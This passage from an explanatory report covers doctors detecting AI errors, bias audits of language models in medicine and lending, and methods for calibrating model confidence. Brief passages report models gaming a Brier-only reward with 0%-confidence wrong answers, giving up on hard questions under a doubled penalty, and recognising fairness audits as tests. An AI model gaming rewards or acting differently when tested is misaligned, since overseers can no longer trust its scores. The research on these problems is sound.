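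GPT-4 made too few errors to show whether the format of its answer affects how often doctors notice them. It was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a diagnosis alone and seven with the list. These were not all the same cases, so some formats may have produced mistakes that were easier to spot. A better test would show every group the same wrong diagnosis, with a different explanation for each.

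### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors might overlook a single error but notice over time that an AI system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who reported working as doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

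The labels did not help predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the treatment and 20% recovered without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so it had no effect. At the end of each experiment, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

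| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors kept treating the two groups differently, and in the first experiment this made the labels look right. The average share of patients who recovered in each group would have been

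high sensitivity: 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

low sensitivity: 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = 48%

A doctor who remembered more recoveries among the patients labelled "high sensitivity" would have remembered correctly, but the extra recoveries happened because the doctor had chosen to treat more of those patients. To discover that the labels were wrong, the doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

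The doctors also saw too few patients to easily rule out a real difference between the groups. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a doctor who expected the labels to be accurate had some reason to keep trusting them.

The doctors' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average doctor left about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity group untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway. Yet doctors rated the treatment as moderately effective even for this group. Trust in the AI doesn't fully explain this, because doctors could have believed its labels without concluding that the treatment worked for patients with low sensitivity.

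Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The doctors had no medical history to consult and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. In practice, a hospital could record the AI's predictions and the outcomes, and compare them for patients who received the same treatment, so that its doctors don't have to judge the AI's reliability from memory.

### What only real care can show

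Doctors in these experiments could not order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day, any of which might expose an error. They also had no other patients waiting, and many knew that the researchers were studying their use of AI, which may have made them more careful. Doctors may therefore be better or worse at noticing mistakes in real care, and experiments with written cases cannot show which.

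*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale, but the notes would look much the same if a doctor accepted one serious error in a hundred cases.

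Researchers can use the Spanish method to study wrong advice without planting dangerous errors in advice about real patients, which would be unethical. The AI produces a suggestion for every patient, and the software shows it to the doctor in a random half of cases. Once follow-up has established the right diagnoses, the researchers can pick out the patients for whom the AI was wrong and compare the doctors' decisions with and without its advice. The difference would measure the harm from wrong advice (L in the earlier example), and the same comparison among the other patients would measure the benefit from right advice (G). The second Pakistani trial could not separate the two.

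Such a trial would have to be large because the errors would be rare. If doctors match a wrong suggestion 56% of the time when they see it and 39% when they don't, researchers would need about 135 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an AI that is wrong for 5% of patients, that means about 5,400 patients in total, and more if a few doctors treat most of them. The trial should also run for many months to show whether doctors check the advice less carefully as they get used to it being right.

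## Whether biased recommendations can be detected and corrected

Doctors often accept an isolated wrong recommendation, but they sometimes catch it because it may conflict with the scan or the symptoms. Bias is harder to catch because each recommendation it affects can look reasonable. Suppose an AI system refuses 25% of loan applications from one group and 20% of equally sound applications from another. A loan officer who reads one of the extra refusals will probably find a believable reason for it, such as high debt. Running the system again won't expose the bias either, because bias, unlike random error, recurs each time.

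Bias in recommendations can be detected only across many cases. A bank would need about 1,100 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 25%. Even then, the groups might differ in savings or income, which could explain the gap.

### Changing one trait at a time

Researchers avoid this problem by giving a model the same case twice with one trait changed. Economists first used this method on employers, who replied more often to CVs with White-sounding names than to identical ones with Black-sounding names. The method also needs fewer cases. In the loan example, about 160 pairs would be enough if changing the trait only ever turned approvals into refusals.

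Language models complicate the method because irrelevant details can change their answers. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, using 9,346 cases based on hospital records. Each patient appeared once as a man and once as a woman, with a matching invented first name. Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of the pairs. But it also changed its rating in 18.5% of cases when only the name was replaced with another of the same gender and race.

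The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of group bias than their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of pairs. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%, a ratio of 2.15 and a gap of 4.4 percentage points. In chest-pain cases, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

### A model biased by design

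Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would notice a bias that the researchers had built into an AI model. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions.

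One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed that figure.

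| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the biased model could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). In one example, the heatmap highlighted bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have rejected that prediction, but three biased predictions were too few to show a pattern.

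Later evidence gives little reason to expect more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they were given AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Written explanations can be even less revealing. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions.

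### Audits of medical advice

In a 2025 audit in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and co-authors gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social labels. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income.

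Advice can justifiably differ between versions of a case, since homelessness, for example, can affect what care a patient needs. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* reports that the researchers therefore compared the advice with doctors' judgements as well as with unlabelled cases. They found no clinical justification for the differences.

Newer models have not consistently done better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with 500 cases and found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

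The 2026 paper *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* repeated the test on OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature. OpenEvidence's advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across sociodemographic labels. But it recommended mental-health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about patients labelled homeless, compared with 9% when the case had no label.

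Race and sex alone may affect recommendations less. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of their 1,386 main comparisons between patients showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the smaller of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

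The choice of model mattered much more. The same White male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model set-up and 93% from another. A hospital that checked only for racial differences could miss this difference between models.

### Audits of lending

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the stated race and credit score. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. When only the applicant's name suggested race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points.

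*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found racial gaps of 1 to 2 points in human lenders' refusal rates after accounting for observable risk, and differences in unobserved risk explained at least some of that gap. GPT-4 Turbo therefore looks worse than human lenders when it is told the applicant's race, and similar to them when it is given only a name, although the two studies measured different things.

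*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed only the neighbourhood in 8,373 applications, matching neighbourhoods by relative income. With Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate in New York was 54.7% for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% for mostly White ones. Mistral-7B refused nearly equal shares, but its stated reasons differed, and some were too vague for an applicant to fix or dispute. Among New York applications it refused in both versions, the stated reason was "other" for 51.3% when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 7.7% when it was mostly White.

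These results may overstate the problem in a real bank. The four models were small, and the prompt listed the neighbourhood's minority share but no credit score. Real lenders had also refused every application in the test, and Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans.

An audit of more recent models found much less bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency care. Only the applicants' names differed, and none of 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. The models could usually tell that a comparison of identical applicants was a test, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, and still detected no bias. The audit could have missed small differences, especially in lending and emergency care.

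Audits are also more useful for detecting bias than for choosing between models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audits on ten leading models and found that the audits differed on which models were most biased. A bank should therefore audit the model and prompt it will use.

### Telling the model to ignore the trait

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to be biased. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. The instruction also lowered the average rate for white applicants by 0.11 points, which would cost a lender money. Reminding the model of the lending laws was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

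Agarwal and colleagues found that prompt instructions sometimes narrowed the refusal gap and sometimes widened it. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen2.5-7B of the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The researchers used a prompt format that most of these models had not learned in training, which may have made the instructions less effective.

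Instructions to avoid bias can also work in simple tests but fail in use. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked in hiring tests with little context. But when the prompt included details about the company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Removing the trait

Young and Matthews' emergency-care audit compared a fairness instruction with removing the patient's name, age and gender. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between changes against women and changes against men, calculated from the published results. A negative figure means more changes went against men. The number in brackets is the model's agreement with the hospital's urgency ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

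| | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 (0.54) | 4.1 (0.51) | 0.0 (0.45) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 (0.60) | 0.6 (0.60) | 0.1 (0.58) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 (0.46) | −4.2 (0.42) | 0.0 (0.42) |

The fairness instruction hardly helped DeepSeek and gave GPT-4.1 Nano a bias against men about as large as DeepSeek's against women. Removing the details almost eliminated the gap in all three models, as expected, because the two versions of each case were then nearly identical. But it also lowered the models' agreement with the hospital, by amounts ranging from slight for Gemini to substantial for DeepSeek. Some of that drop probably came from removing age, which is legitimate medical evidence.

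Removing a trait from the input doesn't help if the model can infer it from other details. Karvonen and Marks found that a historically Black college on a CV could bias hiring decisions. They tried to remove the information inside the model instead, by measuring how its internal activity differed between groups and shifting that activity to the midpoint whenever the model ran. This cut the gaps between groups to below 2.5% in every test, including those where CVs listed colleges. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital or bank renting a commercial model usually lacks. It could also do harm in medicine, where a patient's sex is often relevant.

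### Retraining on balanced data

Developers can instead retrain a model on data in which each group appears equally often, or add copies of the training text with the genders reversed. This helps if the model was inaccurate for one group because the training data included few examples of that group. But Agarwal and colleagues cite research on lending models which found that balancing the data did not guarantee equal treatment of otherwise identical applicants.

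Wrong labels are one possible reason that balancing the training data fails to remove bias. Suppose 20% of both men and women in a hospital's records had heart failure, but doctors diagnosed all of the men and only 70% of the women. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women would still estimate the risk at 20% for men and 14% for women. The hospital would have to correct the diagnoses, which takes much more work than balancing the numbers. Balancing can also waste data. With records of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, cutting the men to 1,000 would discard 80% of the records and could make the model less accurate for men.

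Retraining can reduce bias when the right answers are available. In stock forecasts, it reduced the extrapolation of past returns more than instructions did. To correct group bias this way, the developer first needs outcome data that the same bias has not distorted.

### Adjusting each group separately

A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still recalibrate its probabilities separately for each group. In the earlier clinic example, where the AI overestimated men's risk and underestimated women's, this would correct the average risk estimate for each group but would not improve the ranking of patients within either group.

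This method needs reliable outcome data for every group, and there may be too little for small groups. It also requires using the protected trait, which the other remedies are meant to leave out. US lenders collect data on protected traits to check their decisions afterwards, but they are not allowed to use those traits when making the decisions.

A well-calibrated model can also be biased. In Young and Matthews' emergency-care audit, men and women with the same DeepSeek urgency rating were admitted to hospital at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. That measure showed little to correct, yet changing a patient from a man to a woman still tended to lower the rating. Admission is also an imperfect check, because doctors' own biases can affect whom they admit.

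### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a disease affects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, with 1,000 patients in each. An AI system estimates each patient's chance of having it at either 60% or 10%, and both estimates are correct in both groups. The hospital tests everyone with a 60% estimate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 60% chance | 600, of whom 360 are ill | 200, of whom 120 are ill |
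| Given a 10% chance | 400, of whom 40 are ill | 800, of whom 80 are ill |
| Ill patients missed | 10% | 40% |
| Healthy patients tested | 40% | 10% |

The system is equally well calibrated for both groups, but it misses four times as large a share of the ill patients in group B. The cause is arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is ill, v the share of tested patients who are ill, and m the share of ill patients missed, then

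share of healthy patients tested = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of healthy patients tested must differ too, unless every tested patient is ill. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is unavoidable except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

The hospital could cut the share of cases missed in group B to 10% by also testing 600 of the 800 patients with a 10% risk, chosen at random. But it would then test 77.5% of the healthy people in group B, and patients with a 10% risk would usually be tested in group B but never in group A. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed cases and unnecessary tests cause. Predictions that better distinguished ill patients from healthy ones would reduce the conflict.

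### Whether a correction lasts

A correction can stop working when the developer updates the model, the hospital rewrites the prompt or the mix of patients changes. The hospital should therefore repeat the trait-swapping audit on its own recent cases after each change. Suppose swapping the trait alters the recommendation in 10% of cases, 6% against one group and 4% against the other. An audit of about 2,000 pairs, each made up of a case and its trait-swapped copy, would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An audit of this size is easy to run because no patient has to take part.

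The audit cannot show whether patients benefit, because doctors may ignore the corrected advice or the correction may make the advice less accurate. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar's team planned to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effects. To test a correction, a hospital could show doctors the corrected advice for a random half of patients and the original advice for the rest, then compare missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests in the two groups. The follow-up used to identify these errors would need to be independent of the AI's recommendation.

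Such a trial would take much longer than an audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed cases from 15% to 10% within one group, researchers would need about 680 ill patients for each version of the advice. If 12% of patients have the disease, they would need to enrol about 11,400 patients from that group in total. The trial should continue through at least one model update, to show whether the correction still works afterwards.

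## Whether calibration training and later correction work

To correct overconfidence, developers and hospitals need a record of the model's past answers and which ones were right. They can use it to look for a better confidence figure, adjust the model's figures after it produces them, retrain the model, or have it withhold doubtful answers. These methods usually work well on cases like those in the record, but they work less well and occasionally do harm when new cases are different.

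### Better signals than stated confidence

Software can estimate a model's confidence from its next-word probabilities instead of asking the model how sure it is. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the software uses the probability the model gave to "B" as its confidence.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90% and 100%, and it stayed above 80% even when they were wrong. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones in five of the models. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

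| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of word probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o was right in 98% of answers whose word probabilities were above the best cutoff and 66% of those below it. The study's figures imply that about 28% of answers fell below the cutoff. A doctor who checked only those would see 87% of the errors. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same questions they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

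Word probabilities were still too high on average. GPT-4o's best cutoff rounded to 100%, and its Brier score was only slightly better with word probabilities (0.09) than with stated confidence (0.10). A doctor could use word probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but should not read them as the chance that an answer is right.

The method also depends on probabilities that the developers of Claude and Gemini did not give users, so the study left those models out. Models that reason at length before answering are a further problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities a small reasoning model gave to its answer words separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72), but had a calibration error of 0.36. Such a model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the words of that answer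 get a high probability even if the reasoning was shaky.

Software can instead ask the model the same question several times and measure confidence by how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 80%. This works with any model, but asking ten times costs ten times as much, and the software must tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Repeating the question reveals random error but not bias, because the same bias recurs in every run.

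*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an agreement-based calibration method on maths problems in eight languages. When set up in some languages and tested in others, the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for word probabilities.

### Adjusting the figures afterwards

Recalibration usually works with odds, which are p / (1 − p). A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The standard formula is

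log(new odds) = a × log(old odds) + b

The developer chooses the values of a and b that would have scored best on the model's past answers. Statisticians call this Platt scaling, or temperature scaling if b is fixed at zero. The table shows what three corrections do.

| Original probability | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 1.73, b = 0 | a = 1, b = −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 19% | 18% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% | 43% |
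| 90% | 75% | 98% | 82% |

A multiplier of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 (90%) becomes 3 to 1 (75%). This pulls every probability towards 50%, which suits an overconfident model. A multiplier above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which suits an underconfident one. The constant b, which here halves the odds, moves every probability in the same direction. This suits a model whose probabilities are generally too high or too low.

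The correction keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. It also cannot make a model's answers less accurate, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes about temperature scaling.

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster corrects hedging by multiplying the log-odds of its forecasts by √3, or about 1.73. Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from training on people's preferences. Averaging several runs may add to it. If two runs find a decisive news story and produce forecasts of 95%, while a third misses it and produces 50%, the average is 80%, which the correction raises to 92%.

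They tested several ways of choosing the correction on questions from ForecastBench.

| How the correction was chosen | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
| √3, taken from earlier theoretical work | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Fitted to a different set of forecasting questions | 0.1104 |

The correction kept only about half of its benefit when it was fitted to different questions. The system needed a correction to beat the superforecasters' median forecast, which scored 0.1110. But the superforecasters' forecasts also improved when the researchers moved them further from 50%, and the best multiplier for them, 1.72, was almost the same as the system's. The system was still ahead when both were corrected.

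Moving a forecast further from 50% helps only if it is already on the correct side of 50%. Moving it from 60% to 67% lowers the squared-error penalty from 0.16 to 0.11 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.36 to 0.45 if it does not. The change lowers the average penalty only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

Other forecasters need different corrections. A formula with about the same effect slightly worsened the averaged forecasts described earlier, and Cassi's system did not use one. An overconfident medical model would need a multiplier below 1.

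Some models need their probabilities shifted in one direction instead. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities after seeing scientific evidence, and had worse Brier scores than a constant guess of 50%. The right answer was "supported" about half the time, but the average probability the models gave it was lower. Telling them to start from 50% helped somewhat. A developer who assumed the models were hedging and used only a multiplier above 1 would have pushed their low probabilities even lower.

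### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each practice question several times, software scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence makes no difference to it. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

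reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With the penalty, the model's average reward is highest when it states 60%. If its chance of being right is p, stating p as its confidence gives an average reward of p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

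The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model trained on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

Doubling the Brier penalty creates a less obvious version of the same problem. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, then earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. In one set of questions, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hard ones and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. It had almost no effect on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. Tan and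 colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on these tended to be less overconfident. Such rewards might suit medicine, where a false claim of certainty can be more harmful than an unnecessary check.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Adding the Brier penalty to the reward for correctness hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% without it) but raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

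Later researchers found a weakness in this training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before training, three models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never gives 30% has almost no chance to learn that 30% would get a higher reward. Even after training with the Brier penalty, a model's confidence was only about 10 points lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39 points lower.

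The researchers' remedy is a preparatory stage in which they have the model answer each question 50 times, then train it to state a confidence halfway between its success rate on that question and the score for the particular answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They also balance the training examples so that high and low confidence figures appear equally often.

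*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The model is rewarded when the first figure matches its success rate on the question and when the second matches whether its answer was right.

The table shows calibration error first on familiar tasks, then on unfamiliar ones. The last row adds the preparatory stage for Qwen3-8B and the second confidence figure for Cohere's model.

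| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (Damani) | Qwen3-8B | Cohere's 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37, then 0.46 | 0.32, then 0.52 | 0.16, then 0.59 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.03, then 0.21 | 0.14, then 0.31 | 0.03, then 0.24 |
| With the later improvement | not tested | 0.09, then 0.18 | 0.02, then 0.18 |

Training for calibration reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks by 40% to 70%, but it was still at least twice as high as on familiar ones. Some results were also much worse than the average. On a test of obscure facts, Cohere's model got only 5% of answers right, and its calibration error was 0.40 even with both confidence figures. A user who had seen only its error of 0.02 on maths would have had no warning of this.

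The Cohere experiments also show that training can improve a model's calibration without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One version, which stated its confidence only before reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.023 on maths but an AUROC of 0.508. It was right 83% of the time and evidently gave nearly every answer about the same confidence. The preparatory stage for Qwen3-8B, used without reinforcement learning, almost halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

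Other researchers have changed how the reward reaches the model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning and confidence separately, so that the two rewards don't interfere, and reports better calibration in several model families. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, however, this did no better on unfamiliar tasks than the ordinary Brier penalty (0.32 against 0.31). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the model's output probabilities and trains those directly, instead of asking the model to write down a number, because written figures tend to collapse to a few values that right and wrong answers share.

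Forecasting questions are a natural source of training data because events eventually settle them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model on different scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version had lower calibration error and a better Brier score than the original model. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the gains from training on real outcomes carried over to 293 Metaculus questions that other people had written.

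This training seems to improve the probabilities more than the underlying forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model on about 2,100 questions. The model scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5 on a variant of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256) but had the lowest calibration error of the models tested. Training most reliably improved calibration and how often the model submitted a forecast.

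### Withholding answers

A system can withhold answers when its confidence falls below a cutoff. With the GPT-4o cutoff from the medical study, it would show doctors about 72% of its answers and leave them to work out the other cases themselves. Of the answers shown, 2% would be wrong.

That 2% depends on how hard the questions are. The cutoff let through 79% of GPT-4o's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o got 89% of the exam questions right. Suppose a hospital's cases are harder and it gets only 60% right, while the cutoff lets through the same shares. The proportion of wrong answers among those shown would be

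(0.40 × 0.13) / (0.40 × 0.13 + 0.60 × 0.79) ≈ 10%

The error rate among the answers doctors see would be five times as high, even though the model was just as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rate would be higher still if the model also became worse at this. The medical study gives some reason to expect such a decline, since the AUROC of Llama 3.1-8b's word probabilities was 0.73 on the American exam but 0.59 on one from mainland China.

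### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

A system can give a list of answers that is long enough to be reliable, instead of withholding an answer. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, and the AI gave the right diagnosis a probability above 4% in 950 of them. If the software lists every diagnosis with a probability above 4% for each new patient, the list should include the right one about 95% of the time.

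This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cutoff comes from the hospital's own record. But a model with poor discrimination has to produce long lists to reach 95%, and a list of fifteen diagnoses doesn't help a doctor much.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that someone could shuffle them together without changing any of the statistics. It also covers the average patient, not every type of patient. Suppose 90% of the past cases were routine and 10% were complex, and the lists included the right diagnosis for 98% of the routine cases and 68% of the complex ones:

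0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

At a referral clinic where half the cases are complex, the same lists would include the right diagnosis only 83% of the time. A doctor there who relied on the advertised 95% would miss more than three times as many diagnoses as expected.

Researchers have adapted the method for such changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses software that estimates which group each new case belongs to. On artificial data with a changed mix of groups, it came closer to the target hit rate than the standard method, which fell short. On a language task, the standard method met its target on average, but its results varied more than those of the adapted method. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones, which improved the hit rate on unfamiliar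 subjects. Neither method helps much if no past cases resemble the new ones.

### When conditions change

Some changes are easier to correct than others. Suppose an AI is well calibrated at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 30% chance. At a general practice where only 2% of patients have the disease, the odds for a patient with the same symptoms and test results would be

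(30/70) × (2/98) / (10/90) ≈ 0.079

This is a probability of about 7%, so without a correction the AI would overstate the risk fourfold. If the disease looks the same in both places, changing b in the recalibration formula is enough, and the practice only needs to know how common the disease is among its patients.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in the kinds of cases. Software can correct for that change by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, provided some exist and the same case would still have the same outcome. If a new strain of the disease causes different symptoms, neither correction works, and the hospital has to collect new outcomes. A forecaster whose record covers only years of growth has the same problem when growth suddenly reverses.

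Recalibration can make calibration worse on new data. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) applied standard corrections to forecasts on 3,208 new questions from the betting market Kalshi, and the corrected forecasts were less well calibrated than the originals. A small language model trained to correct the forecasts did improve them. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of an open model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

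*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found the opposite. It fitted a correction to each of three datasets in turn and applied each correction to the other two datasets, and calibration improved every time. Occasionally a correction fitted to another dataset worked better than the dataset's own. One possible reason is that the model was wrong in the same direction on all three. If a model is overconfident everywhere, almost any moderate multiplier below 1 will help. Reusing a correction is most dangerous when the model is overconfident on the old cases but underconfident on the new ones, because the correction then adds to the error.

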